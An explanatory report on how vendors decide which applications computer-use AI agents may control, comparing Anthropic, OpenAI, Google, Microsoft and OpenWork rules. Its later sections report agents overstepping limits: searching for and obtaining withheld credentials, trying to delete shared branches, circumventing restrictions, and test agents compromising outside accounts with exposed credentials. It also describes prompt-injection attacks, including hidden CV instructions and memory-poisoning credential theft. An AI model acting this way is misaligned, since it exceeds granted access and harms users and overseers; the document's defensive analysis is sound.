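# Which software an AI agent should not control, and how that is decided

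## How an agent operates an application, and what it means to forbid one

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading the screen and operating applications with clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic offers one in the desktop app for its Claude models, and OpenAI offers one in Codex, its coding product. Both run on macOS and Windows, though Codex gained computer use on Windows only on 29 May 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Computer Use on Windows*). Such an agent can operate most things that a person can, from a calculator to a brokerage account, so its makers and users have to decide which applications it may never touch, which it may only look at, and which need a person's approval first. The effect of a prohibition depends on how the agent reaches the application.

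### The loop of screenshots and actions

The language model in an agent controls a computer by exchanging messages with an ordinary program, which moves the pointer and presses the keys. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a reference page for developers, describes the cycle. The program sends the model the user's task, the model requests a screenshot, and the program returns it. The model then chooses an action, such as clicking at specific screen coordinates or typing text, and the program performs it. A new screenshot shows the result, and the cycle repeats until the model determines that the task is complete.

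The model can also send several actions together, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The program performs them in order and stops at the first failure. A batch can finish a multistep operation before anyone has seen the next screen, so Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to require it before each action.

Every click passes through the intermediate program, so that program can enforce a prohibition by blocking forbidden actions, even when the model outputs a command to perform them.

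On a Mac, the program needs two permissions from the operating system. Screen Recording, which Apple now labels "Screen & System Audio Recording", lets it capture the display. Accessibility, named after the features for disabled users through which one program can control others, lets it click, type and scroll. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* describes how Codex also uses these features to read the "accessibility hierarchy" of an open application, a structure that Apple apparently built for screen readers. The user has to grant Accessibility by hand, and Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that this also gives the program access to contacts, calendar and other information.

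Both permissions apply to the agent's program and do not specify which applications it can operate. The vendor's own software determines that afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the macOS permissions let Codex see and operate applications, while separate approvals inside Codex determine which ones. If the vendor's software fails to stop the agent from operating a banking application, macOS ordinarily will not stop it either.

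### The user's logins, and no sandbox

An agent that works this way needs no account of its own because it acts inside the session the user has already opened, where the mail program is connected and the browser is signed in to shops and banks. OpenAI warns that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account. Anthropic holds users responsible for whatever Claude does on their behalf, including purchases and sent messages. Some limits remain. For example, Codex cannot authenticate as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts.

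Vendors isolate much of an agent's other work in a sandbox, which confines a program to the resources assigned to it. In Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks, the code that Claude writes runs in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, with no connection to the user's home or company network. Claude's ordinary file operations reach only the folders that the user has connected. Computer use lacks both restrictions, and Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that Claude can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders through an approved application. Cowork normally asks before it permanently deletes a file, but that protection does not cover computer use.

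Developers can run an agent in a sandbox, and Anthropic advises those who build their own to use a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer) with minimal privileges and no login details. Such an agent can do little damage, but it also cannot reach the documents, accounts and installed programs that most people would want it to use. The consumer products give up this isolation to make the agent more useful. They still have safeguards, but these restrain an agent that is already working on the real desktop. Anthropic, for example, asks the user to approve each application and scans for signs of manipulation.

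### Other routes to the same service

Claude usually controls the screen only as a last resort. In Cowork, it first looks for a connector, a link that exchanges data with a service such as Gmail or Slack without opening any window. If there is none, it may work in a browser before turning to the screen. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, Anthropic has Claude try a connector, then a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), then an extension that works inside the Chrome browser, and finally screen control. Screen control comes last because it is slower and goes wrong more often. For example, fetching messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer.

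Suppose a user blocks the Slack application in Claude's computer-use settings. Claude can no longer click in Slack's window, but it can still read messages through the Slack connector if the user has set that up, and it may still be able to use Slack's website in the browser. To keep Claude out of Slack entirely, the user has to block these routes too.

Vendors sometimes forbid an agent to control an application through the screen because they want it to do the work another way. Under computer use, Claude Code lets Claude see a browser but not click in it, and click in a terminal (the window for shell commands) but not type. Anthropic says these limits steer Claude toward the dedicated tool. An agent that cannot press a button in Chrome through the screen may still press it through the Chrome extension. OpenAI says it bars Codex from operating terminal applications because this could bypass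 Codex's security policies, but Codex runs shell commands all the time under separate sandbox and approval rules. In these cases the prohibition moves an activity to a channel that the vendor can supervise better. The prohibition also has gaps, because an action in a permitted application can affect a forbidden one.

### Three sources of harm

Prompt injection is text placed in a page, message or file that the agent treats as an instruction. David C gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a line in a CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. The applicant gets an interview without having access to the recruiter's system. Anything that appears on a computer-use agent's screen can be used for the same trick.

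David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can fix that flaw because databases can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation and receives the user's request and the applicant's CV as one stream of text, from which it predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can manipulate it into misusing its privileges, and doubts that anyone will ever remove the weakness completely. He recommends using controls outside the model to limit what the system can do.

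Recent test results are better than this argument might suggest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models working with an automated check on their actions, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of Codex. However, the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so the results are weak evidence of how well these models would resist an attacker who adapts to the model in use.

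An injection does damage only if the agent can both read untrusted material and take an action that hurts the user, as Anthropic points out in its safety guidance for Cowork. Forbidding an application can remove either condition. Forbidding the mail program keeps the agent from reading strangers' messages there, and forbidding the banking application leaves it one fewer way to move money.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes honest mistakes from overeager behaviour. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges the facts, for example by taking a shared resource for a private test copy. An overeager agent understands the goal but exceeds its instructions to reach it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and searched the machine for other access tokens without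 asking. In another, a user asked for old branches (parallel versions of a code project) to be cleaned up, and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server. Both agents were issuing commands, but an agent that clicks through an application could behave the same way. Anthropic also lists misaligned models, which have goals of their own, as a possible cause of harm, but says it does not currently see this in practice.

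The distinction matters because most defences address only one of these causes. A filter for planted instructions doesn't prevent an agent from misreading a screen, and clearer requests from the user reduce mistakes but don't stop an attacker. Overeager behaviour is hard to detect because it resembles good problem-solving. Anthropic's automated check let through 17% of 52 real cases, and in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The developer and commentator Simon Willison worries more about injection than about accidents. The ranking matters less when deciding which applications to forbid, since a program that refuses to operate the banking application protects it against all three causes.

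### What "off-limits" can mean

Vendors and users call an application off-limits in four different situations: software blocks the agent from using it, software limits the agent's control over it, the vendor has trained the model to avoid it, or the vendor advises the user not to allow it. Anthropic applies all four to share trading in one product or another, so a trading application is a convenient test case. A user might ask the agent to summarise a portfolio, and the model might misread the screen and try to press the button that places an order.

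An enforced block prevents the agent from using an application at all. Cowork, for example, blocks some trading and cryptocurrency applications by default and denies the model's request to use them. This prevents both the mistaken order and the summary.

A control tier is a fixed limit on what an agent can do in an application, such as view only, click only or full control. Claude Code's desktop app puts trading platforms in the view-only tier. Claude can read the user's portfolio from screenshots, but the desktop app will not carry out its clicks, so Claude cannot place an order. View-only access still exposes the user's holdings to Claude, and misleading text in the window could influence what Claude does in an application where it has full control.

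Trained avoidance works differently because the model that can make the mistake is also the safeguard. Anthropic trains Claude not to engage in stock trading, but if the model mistakes an order button for a link to further details, that training may never come into play. Anthropic says these guardrails "aren't absolute" and tells users not to rely on them in place of a block. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a rule instilled by training holds only with some probability, which varies with the input. Even if a check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can search for inputs that make it fail.

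Advice acts earliest, by influencing whether the user approves an application. Anthropic strongly advises against using the agent to manage investments, and a user who follows that advice never approves an investment application. Once a user has approved one, the advice does not stop the agent from clicking in it.

Only the block and the tier would reliably stop this order, and they cover just the application's window, not the broker's website.

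### Lists, approvals and least privilege

A blocklist names the applications or sites that the agent may not use and leaves everything else permitted or subject to approval. An allowlist names the only ones it may use, and the software refuses the rest. The difference matters most for an application that nobody has thought about, which the agent can use under a blocklist, perhaps after asking for approval, but can't use under an allowlist until someone adds it. Cowork gives users a blocklist for applications. Anthropic suggests an allowlist of internet domains for developers' own agents.

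Per-app approval is a prompt in which the user allows or refuses the agent access to one application. In Claude Code the answer normally lasts for the session, and Codex also offers a permanent "Always allow". How much protection this gives depends on whether people read the prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% rejected a plainly dangerous command inserted into a prompt, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already answered fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Those prompts each concerned a single command. Prompts about whole applications come up far less often, so users may tire of them less, but one approval can give the agent access to everything in the application for hours.

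Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* applies it to holiday research, advising users to run the agent in a browser mode that is signed out of everything if the task requires no login. Christodorescu and colleagues give a narrower example, in which a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but could not reach the rest of GitLab or the user's other browser sessions. These limits would have to change as soon as the user asked for something else.

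A list of applications can't be that precise, because it can only allow or block the browser as a whole. Finer rules are hard to write at the level of clicks. A click at a certain point on the screen may post a comment or delete a project, and the two can't be distinguished by their coordinates. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one attempt to solve this, a research system called ceLLMate, which applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to a website, where a deletion and a comment look different. The method depends on information from the people who run the site, and it works only for browser agents.

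## What the vendors' published lists forbid

The makers of computer-use agents publish their restrictions in help pages and product manuals, which rarely name individual applications. Most rules restrict a kind of software, such as terminals or trading platforms, and some restrict a kind of action, such as buying something or emptying the trash. The vendors differ on which software to restrict. OpenAI blocks terminals but lets Codex use a browser, Anthropic limits both, and Microsoft publishes no list of forbidden applications for its agent on Windows.

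### Anthropic's tiers and warnings on the desktop

Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the manual for Claude Code's desktop app, sets out three control tiers. Browsers and trading platforms are view only, so Claude can see them in screenshots but can't interact with them. Terminals and code editors are click only, which means Claude can click and scroll but can't type or use keyboard shortcuts. Claude has full control of all other apps, including typing, dragging and keyboard shortcuts. The approval prompt shows the app's tier, which users can't change.

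"Everything else" includes password managers, disk-erasing programs, mail programs and banks' desktop applications. Under these rules, Claude would get full control of any of them once the user approves, unless Anthropic blocks them separately. The tiers restrict only trading software and a few other kinds, for which Claude mostly has another tool.

Some applications carry an extra warning in the approval prompt. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, which covers the terminal version of Claude Code, lists three such warnings. The one for terminals and code editors is "Equivalent to shell access". The warning for Finder, the Mac's file manager, is that Claude can read or write any file, and the one for System Settings is that Claude can change system settings. The desktop app shows similar warnings on Windows for File Explorer and Settings. Anthropic says "these apps aren't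 blocked" and leaves the user to judge whether the task is worth the access.

Only terminals and code editors get both a warning and a tier limit. Browsers are strictly limited, without a warning. Once the user sees the warning for Finder or System Settings and clicks "Allow for this session", Claude can do anything in that application that the user's account permits, because no tier limits it. The user's answer to the prompt is therefore the main safeguard for two of the most powerful applications on a Mac.

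Users can add their own prohibitions. The desktop app has a "Denied apps" setting that automatically rejects Claude's requests to use the apps listed there. The terminal version doesn't have this setting yet, so users have to refuse an app each time Claude asks for it.

### Two accounts of trading software

Anthropic's pages conflict on trading applications. Both developer manuals put trading platforms in the view-only tier, but the support page for computer use in Cowork lists investment platforms, trading platforms and cryptocurrency among the sensitive applications that are "blocked by default".

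The support page introduces computer use as a feature of both Cowork and Claude Code in the same desktop application, and it doesn't limit the block to Cowork, which suggests that the two products don't have different rules. Anthropic may instead block certain trading applications by name and let Claude view the others, which would fit the word "some". One of the pages could also be out of date.

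Either rule would stop Claude from placing an order by clicking in the trading window, but only the block would keep the user's holdings out of its screenshots. A user who wants the block can guarantee it by adding the application to their own denied list.

Banking applications are less protected. Anthropic advises users not to give Claude access to banking, healthcare or government applications, and strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts, legal documents or medical information. It also trains Claude to avoid transferring funds and modifying or deleting files. These measures don't block access, so if a user approves a banking application despite the advice, Claude will presumably get full control of it, unless Anthropic classes it as a trading platform or as one of the applications that are "off-limits by default". Anthropic doesn't say which applications those are.

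### Forbidden actions in Claude's browser extension

In Claude in Chrome, the extension that lets Claude work in the user's own browser, Anthropic forbids actions as well as sites. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists nine things that Claude may not do whatever permissions the user has given:

- make purchases or financial transactions
- execute trades or investment transactions
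- give investment or financial advice
- create accounts
- handle sensitive credit card or identity data
- download files from untrusted sources
- delete things permanently, which includes emptying the trash and deleting emails
- modify system files
- complete instructions that come from emails or web content

The last item is a rule against prompt injection, and the others mostly limit the damage if an injection succeeds or Claude makes a mistake.

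Other actions always require the user's explicit permission: changing permission settings, granting authorisations, and entering potentially sensitive information into a website. A user who has chosen "Always allow actions on this site" still gets a prompt for the last two and for downloads.

A rule about actions, unlike a rule about sites, applies even to a shop that nobody has classified, but something has to recognise that a click is a purchase. In the extension's automatic mode, a safety check reviews every action before it happens. Anthropic says that nothing checks Claude's actions automatically in "Skip all approvals" mode, so the prohibitions there presumably depend on the model's training. In Claude Code's built-in browser, by contrast, Anthropic runs its safety classifiers on clicks and typing at outside websites in every permission mode.

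The browser rules are also inconsistent. The permissions guide forbids purchases and new accounts even with the user's permission. The desktop manual says Claude won't buy items or create accounts in the built-in browser "without your input", which suggests that it will if the user agrees. Yet Anthropic says the built-in browser and the extension use the same safety model. The permissions guide lets the user approve entering sensitive data, but Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude is prohibited from doing.

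Anthropic also blocks Claude from opening adult sites and known sites for pirated content, and Claude asks permission before opening financial sites. Anthropic says it has probably missed some sites in these categories and asks users to report them.

### OpenAI's short list of blocks

OpenAI has fewer rules for Codex, but they are outright blocks rather than limits. Codex can't operate terminal applications or Codex itself, since either could let it bypass OpenAI's security policies. For example, if Codex could click in its own window, it could choose "Always allow" in answer to its own requests. It also can't authenticate as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts.

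OpenAI's published rules let Codex use any other application, including a brokerage application, once the user approves it. OpenAI advises users to stay present while Codex works with payment or credential settings, to keep sensitive applications closed unless the task needs them, and to avoid tasks that require secrets unless they can approve each step. Codex "may also ask" before sensitive or disruptive actions, but OpenAI doesn't specify which ones.

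These rules seem to date from late May 2026. OpenAI's page describes "locked use", which lets Codex work on a Mac after the screen has locked. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported the feature on 22 May. The page still lists macOS as the only platform, although Windows support arrived a week later. Locked use also shows that OpenAI's ban on security prompts is narrow. With the user's prior consent, Codex installs a component that helps unlock the Mac, and it can then unlock the Mac briefly during a task. Codex covers every display while it works and locks the Mac again if anyone touches the keyboard or pointer.

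OpenAI's other guidance doesn't repeat the blocks. *Using your computer and browser*, written for the ChatGPT desktop app, explains how users can choose which applications ChatGPT can use and names none as forbidden. *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains how administrators can allow or block individual applications on macOS and Windows, and it doesn't mention any built-in prohibition either. OpenAI may well apply the same blocks everywhere, but a Windows user can't tell from these two pages whether the agent can operate PowerShell, a Windows program for typed commands.

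The user can also turn off some permission requests. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes a test in which reviewers turned on an option that lets ChatGPT use any application. They kept its overall permissions at the default level, under which it should still ask before doing anything critical. With that option on, the user no longer decides about each application, so the protection depends on ChatGPT recognising a critical action.

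### Google's confirmations in Chrome

Gemini, Google's AI model, can carry out tasks inside the Chrome browser. Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, set out Gemini's restrictions on 8 December in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Parker describes three points at which the user has to confirm.

Before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking transactions or personal medical information, Chrome checks the address against a fixed list and asks the user. The check is deterministic, meaning the same address always gives the same result, so an error by the model can't change it. Chrome also asks before it signs in to a site with a saved password. The agent "will try to pause" before it completes a purchase, sends a message or does something else with serious consequences, and will either ask permission or have the user take the last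 step. Parker's wording is weaker for these actions, probably because software can look up an address in a list but has to interpret a page to identify a button that completes a purchase.

None of these rules forbids a site or an action outright. A user who confirms can send the agent to a bank's website. Google's design also has a stricter limit, which varies by task. Separate software decides which websites are relevant to the task, and whether the agent may only read each one or may also click and type there. The read-only group resembles Anthropic's view-only tier, except that sites aren't assigned to it permanently. A bank's website might be open to the agent when the user asks about a payment but not when the user asks for a recipe. The software that makes this decision doesn't see untrusted web content, so text planted on a page can't influence it directly.

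That is much closer to least privilege than any fixed list. However, Google's first version left out the design's separate read-only set and kept only the set of sites where the agent can both read and act. Parker expected to adjust the system after seeing how it affected people's tasks.

### Microsoft's separate account

Microsoft restricts its Windows agent, Copilot Actions, mainly by giving it a separate account. The agent is an experimental feature that clicks, types and scrolls in Windows applications. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features*, last updated on 5 December 2025, it works in a separate Windows session and by default can use every application installed for all users of the computer. Microsoft doesn't name any application that the agent can't use. The owner can keep the agent out of an application by installing it only for particular users.

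Files have tighter rules. The agent can request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. Microsoft also states as a principle that an agent must not have more rights, including administrative rights, than the user who started it. For sensitive steps, Microsoft says only that Copilot Actions "might request additional user approval".

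The agent's separate account partly makes up for the lack of a list. Claude and Codex act inside the user's own session, whereas Copilot Actions runs applications under the agent's account, as Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains. Windows programs usually keep their settings and saved logins in each user's profile, so a password manager or mail program that the agent opens would normally start without the user's data, leaving little to steal or damage. The account does not protect documents in the six folders once the user has shared them.

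Microsoft has also given agents direct access to software that Anthropic treats with caution. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced built-in connectors that let agents use File Explorer and System Settings without clicking through the windows. Windows asks for the user's permission before an agent runs a connector. Anthropic also allows an agent to change system settings with consent, but adds a warning.

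In *Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows*, Chen (2026) reported in October 2026 that Microsoft had since made its Execution Containers generally available on Windows 11. These enforce an access policy from outside the agent, which can't change its own permissions. They serve the same purpose as OpenAI's ban on Codex operating itself, but should be harder to get round because they don't depend on keeping the agent out of one window.

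Copilot has more conventional restrictions in Edge, Microsoft's browser. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* gives adult and gambling sites as examples of sites that Edge blocks. While Copilot is browsing, it cannot access saved passwords, autofill data or wallet information. It asks for the user's attention before it buys an item, books a reservation, sends an email or deletes a calendar event, and on banking and email sites it may ask the user to watch or take over. However, Copilot can use the browser's cookies, so it is signed in wherever the user is.

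By contrast, an agent that a company builds in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can by default operate any website or application, according to Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)*. The builder can turn on an allowlist, which stops the agent from acting in unlisted software but not from opening it. If the list contains only Edge and microsoft.com, the agent can still use Edge's search bar to open Bing, but it will fail when it tries to click anything there. Microsoft recommends also restricting the machine itself so that only the necessary applications can run.

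Builders can choose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model for such an agent. Claude Code's three tiers don't apply there, because Anthropic's desktop software enforces them, not the model. The same model could therefore be limited to viewing a trading application in Claude Code but have no limit in Copilot Studio.

### OpenWork's narrower sessions

OpenWork is a desktop agent that lets users choose the model provider. Its Mac preview has some of the tightest published rules. OpenWork's *Work in desktop apps* excludes terminal applications, system permission settings and OpenWork itself, much as OpenAI does for Codex. For other software, the user approves a single window and chooses whether the agent may read it, use the controls the application exposes through its accessibility features, or use the mouse and keyboard.

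These scopes resemble Anthropic's tiers, but the user chooses a scope for the task, whereas Anthropic sets the tier by the kind of application. A user could let OpenWork read a banking window without letting it click, while Claude Code has no such setting for an application in its full-control tier. An OpenWork approval lasts at most 15 minutes, and the agent has to ask again to change the application or the scope. OpenWork masks standard password fields only if the application marks them correctly, so users are told to enter passwords themselves.

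### The rules side by side

The table compares the published rules by kind of software. "Capped" means the agent can use the software with limited control. "Approval needed" means the vendor discusses this kind of software and the agent can open it if the user consents. "Not mentioned" means the vendor has published no specific rule, so its general rule applies, which for Claude, Codex and OpenWork is per-app approval. Google's column covers only an agent inside Chrome, so it has no rules for desktop software.

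| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google | OpenWork |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| **Date of rules** | Undated | About May 2026 | December 2025 for Windows, undated for Edge | 8 December 2025 | Undated |
| **Credential stores** | Not mentioned | Advice only | Blocked in Edge (saved passwords), not mentioned for Windows | Approval needed | Advice only |
| **Disk tools** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
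| **Trading and payment software** | Trading blocked or capped, depending on the page; banking advice only; purchases blocked in Chrome | Advice only | Approval needed in Edge, not mentioned for Windows | Approval needed | Not mentioned |
| **Terminals** | Capped (click only) | Blocked | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Blocked |
| **Browsers** | Capped (view only) | Approval needed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Advice only (use the built-in browser) |
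| **System settings** | Approval needed, with a warning | Blocked for administrator sign-in and security prompts, otherwise advice only | Approval needed | Not mentioned | Blocked for permission settings |
| **The agent itself** | Capped in the terminal version (own window hidden from screenshots) | Blocked | Blocked from changing its own permissions (October 2026) | Not mentioned | Blocked |

None of these vendors specifically forbids agents from controlling programs that format, partition or erase disks, even though a mistake in one could destroy everything on a drive. Some general rules would help, since many such operations require an administrator's password, which Codex can't supply, and Anthropic trains Claude to avoid deleting files. But a user who wants to keep Claude out of a disk tool altogether has to block it themselves.

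Password managers are almost as neglected. The rules in Edge and Chrome protect logins saved in those browsers but don't cover separate applications such as 1Password or Bitwarden. OpenAI came closest to a ban. Its documentation once ruled out entering credentials or using password managers in ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, but Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August 2026. Panaversity, which is not one of the vendors, suggests in its online guide to Claude's computer use that users put 1Password and Bitwarden on their own denied lists, along with banking, investment and health applications and any messaging applications that hold sensitive conversations.

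### Common ground, differences and unpublished lists

The vendors agree most about software that could loosen the agent's restrictions. Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenWork all limit terminals. OpenAI and OpenWork also keep the agent out of its own window, and Microsoft's containers prevent an agent from changing its permissions. This makes sense for the vendors, since every other rule depends on these limits.

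The vendors also protect users' money, but in different ways. Anthropic prevents Claude from clicking in trading software and forbids purchases in Chrome. Google and Microsoft let their browser agents proceed once the user has confirmed or is watching. OpenAI gives advice about payment settings and, on the desktop, leaves the decision to the user. The disagreement is partly about usefulness, since an agent that can fill a shopping basket but not pay for it saves the user less work. Google keeps most of the convenience by leaving only the last step to the user.

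The vendors' rules for browsers differ more because of product design than caution. Anthropic can limit Claude to viewing the browser because it offers a separate extension for web tasks. OpenAI also has a Chrome extension, but on its computer-use page it lists tasks that need a browser among the good uses of screen control, and asks users to review Codex's actions there as if they were their own.

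The number of applications a vendor forbids is a poor guide to how safe its product is. Microsoft names none for Copilot Actions, but an agent in a separate account may do less harm than one that has a long blocklist and runs in the user's own session. Anthropic has the most detailed tiers, but its agent gets full control of any approved application that isn't a browser, terminal, code editor or trading platform. A comparison of lists should consider what each agent could do if its list failed.

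Much of the information needed for that comparison is missing. Anthropic doesn't publish its list of off-limits applications or say how it decides that something is a trading platform. Parker gives two examples of sensitive sites but not Google's list, and Microsoft describes Edge's blocked sites only by category. OpenAI doesn't define the "sensitive or disruptive" actions that may trigger a prompt. Some of this secrecy could be justified, since an attacker could search a published list for omissions.

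It also prevents users from checking their own software in advance. Someone with an unusual brokerage application can't look up whether Anthropic has classified it. They have to ask Claude to open it and see whether the request fails, or whether the prompt offers view-only access or full control. Similarly, Anthropic asks users to report missing sites, but they discover that a site is missing only when Claude opens it.

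## Password managers and other software that holds credentials

Password managers seem an obvious candidate for any list of forbidden applications, though few of the vendors' published rules mention them. Password managers, system keychains and browsers' saved logins are all credential stores, meaning software that keeps credentials. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, a key, a token (a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password) or a session cookie, which keeps a browser signed in to a website.

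### Credentials and confidential records

A stolen password lets a thief act as the user, for example by reading mail, placing orders or locking the owner out, whereas a stolen health file gives the thief information. A thief who steals a whole credential store gets access to every account in it. Even one stolen credential can lead to others, because people reuse passwords and many sites let whoever controls a mailbox reset the password.

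Criminals already make heavy use of stolen logins. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper about attacks on chatbot accounts, cites a finding by the security group Cisco Talos that intruders used valid accounts in 26% of the incidents it handled in 2023. The paper also cites an estimate by the company Specops that malware has stolen more than a billion credentials. These figures show that logins are valuable to thieves, but they don't measure how often agents leak them.

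Records matter at least as much as credentials, since a user can replace a leaked password in minutes but nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again. But an agent often has to read a record to help with it and rarely needs to know a password, so credentials can have a stricter rule without limiting the agent much. Chrome already works this way. Once the user confirms, Gemini can open a medical site and read the page, but Parker explains that the model never has direct access to stored passwords.

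Some items contain both records and credentials. A payment card account, for example, includes a list of past transactions, which is a record, and a security code, which helps someone spend money. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) proposes finer permissions for agents and treats the two as separate resources, so a user could share the list of transactions without the code.

### Planted instructions

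If an agent can read a credential store, an attacker may be able to obtain the user's passwords by planting instructions in something else the agent reads. One defence is training the model to refuse such instructions, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed.

The security firm LayerX tested six AI browser tools in 2026, and all six leaked sensitive data (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). The tools included ChatGPT Atlas and Comet (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*), and the guardrails failed in all six. Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by 30 June.

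*Bad Memory* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tested attacks that plant instructions in files that agents consult as memory, trying each one ten times. Attempts to extract credentials never succeeded against GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus, but they did better against the weaker GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku. Ten trials can't rule out much, since an attack that works 20% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of failing all ten. A different attack often got almost all the models, including the two strong ones, to use a tool without authorisation. The stronger models may have learned to recognise credential theft in particular. Models have kept improving since, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a prompt injection test by an outside company, Gray Swan.

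A firmer defence is to have a separate program check identity, so that access to stored data does not depend on the model's judgement. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested an agent built on Google's protocol for payments by agents, in which the model judged whose stored data it could retrieve. Planted instructions led it to expose another user's data in two of ten trials and to partly attempt this in three more. The model accepted a false claim of identity, although the cryptography was not broken.

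An attacker may not need access to the credential store. In tests by *MUZZLE* (2026), an automated system for attacking web agents, an agent submitted the user's credentials to a fake login page. People fall for fake pages too. A password manager protects both if it fills a password only on the site where the user saved it, however convincing an imitation looks.

### Secrets on the screen

A password can also leak without an attacker. Any password visible in a screenshot enters the model's context, the text and images it is working from. It can then end up in conversation histories and logs, where anyone with access can read it. Many users have also pasted credentials into the context themselves. According to SiliconANGLE's *1Password brings secure credential access to Anthropic’s Claude* (2026), people who wanted an agent to sign in somewhere generally had to do this or stop and sign in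 by hand.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it gathered all the variables set on the computer and leaked live passwords. Across ten sessions, the assistant read entire configuration files and exposed passwords for working systems and tokens for a personnel system, despite warnings from earlier sessions.

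The defence that matters here is to keep secrets out of anything the agent reads.

### Sessions that are already open

An agent in a browser where the user is already signed in doesn't need a password. Blocking its access to the password manager therefore doesn't stop an attacker who manipulates the agent from doing whatever the account allows while the session lasts. Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* reports that, with the user's permission, Google's Spark agent can work in signed-in accounts and use saved passwords.

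Defences for open sessions have to limit where the agent goes and what it does there. Chrome restricts Gemini to websites relevant to the task, and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action Gemini proposes and vetoes any that do not serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text planted on the page can't reach it directly. This leaves it with less context, but Parker argues that its job is also simpler because it only has to approve or reject.

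That check still relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. Signing out of accounts that the task does not need is cruder but more dependable.

### Theft of the agent's own tokens

Agents have credentials of their own, including the token that keeps them signed in to the vendor and tokens for connected services such as GitHub, where programmers store code. An attacker whose malware copies these tokens can access the same services without going through the agent.

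A flaw in OpenAI's Codex made it possible to steal developers' GitHub tokens and reach their private code, according to OECD's *OpenAI Codex Flaw Exposed GitHub Credentials via Command Injection* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the researchers who found the flaw showed that credentials stored on a developer's own computer could be used in the same attack, and that one attacker could have compromised several people on a shared project. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

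Most of the defences are the same as for any valuable token. Describing its internal use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) says it keeps Codex's login tokens in the operating system's secure keyring rather than an ordinary file. It also ties Codex to the company's own workspace, so that Codex's activity appears in the company's logs, and requires approval before Codex connects to an unfamiliar internet domain.

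The user's login to the AI service needs protection too. *Beware EviLLM* found that ChatGPT did not guard a user's custom instructions against unauthorised changes. Someone with a stolen login could alter those instructions so that ChatGPT would later write insecure code for the victim, who might not notice for a long time.

### Credentials the agent finds for itself

An agent sometimes searches for credentials without being attacked, and it may be trying to help the user. In the incident from Anthropic's log, an agent got a login error and searched the machine for other tokens.

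Anthropic reports more serious cases in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organisations in April 2026. Earlier versions searched for credentials and in several cases obtained ones Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including those for messaging services and code storage. Occasionally, the model tried to get round an obstacle after the software had explicitly warned it not to. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to circumvent restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs during internal use. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. It says the final version is greatly improved but probably still has this tendency.

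OpenAI found that agents it was testing used exposed credentials in July 2026 to enter outside services, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Decoder reports that the agents also compromised four accounts on four other services.

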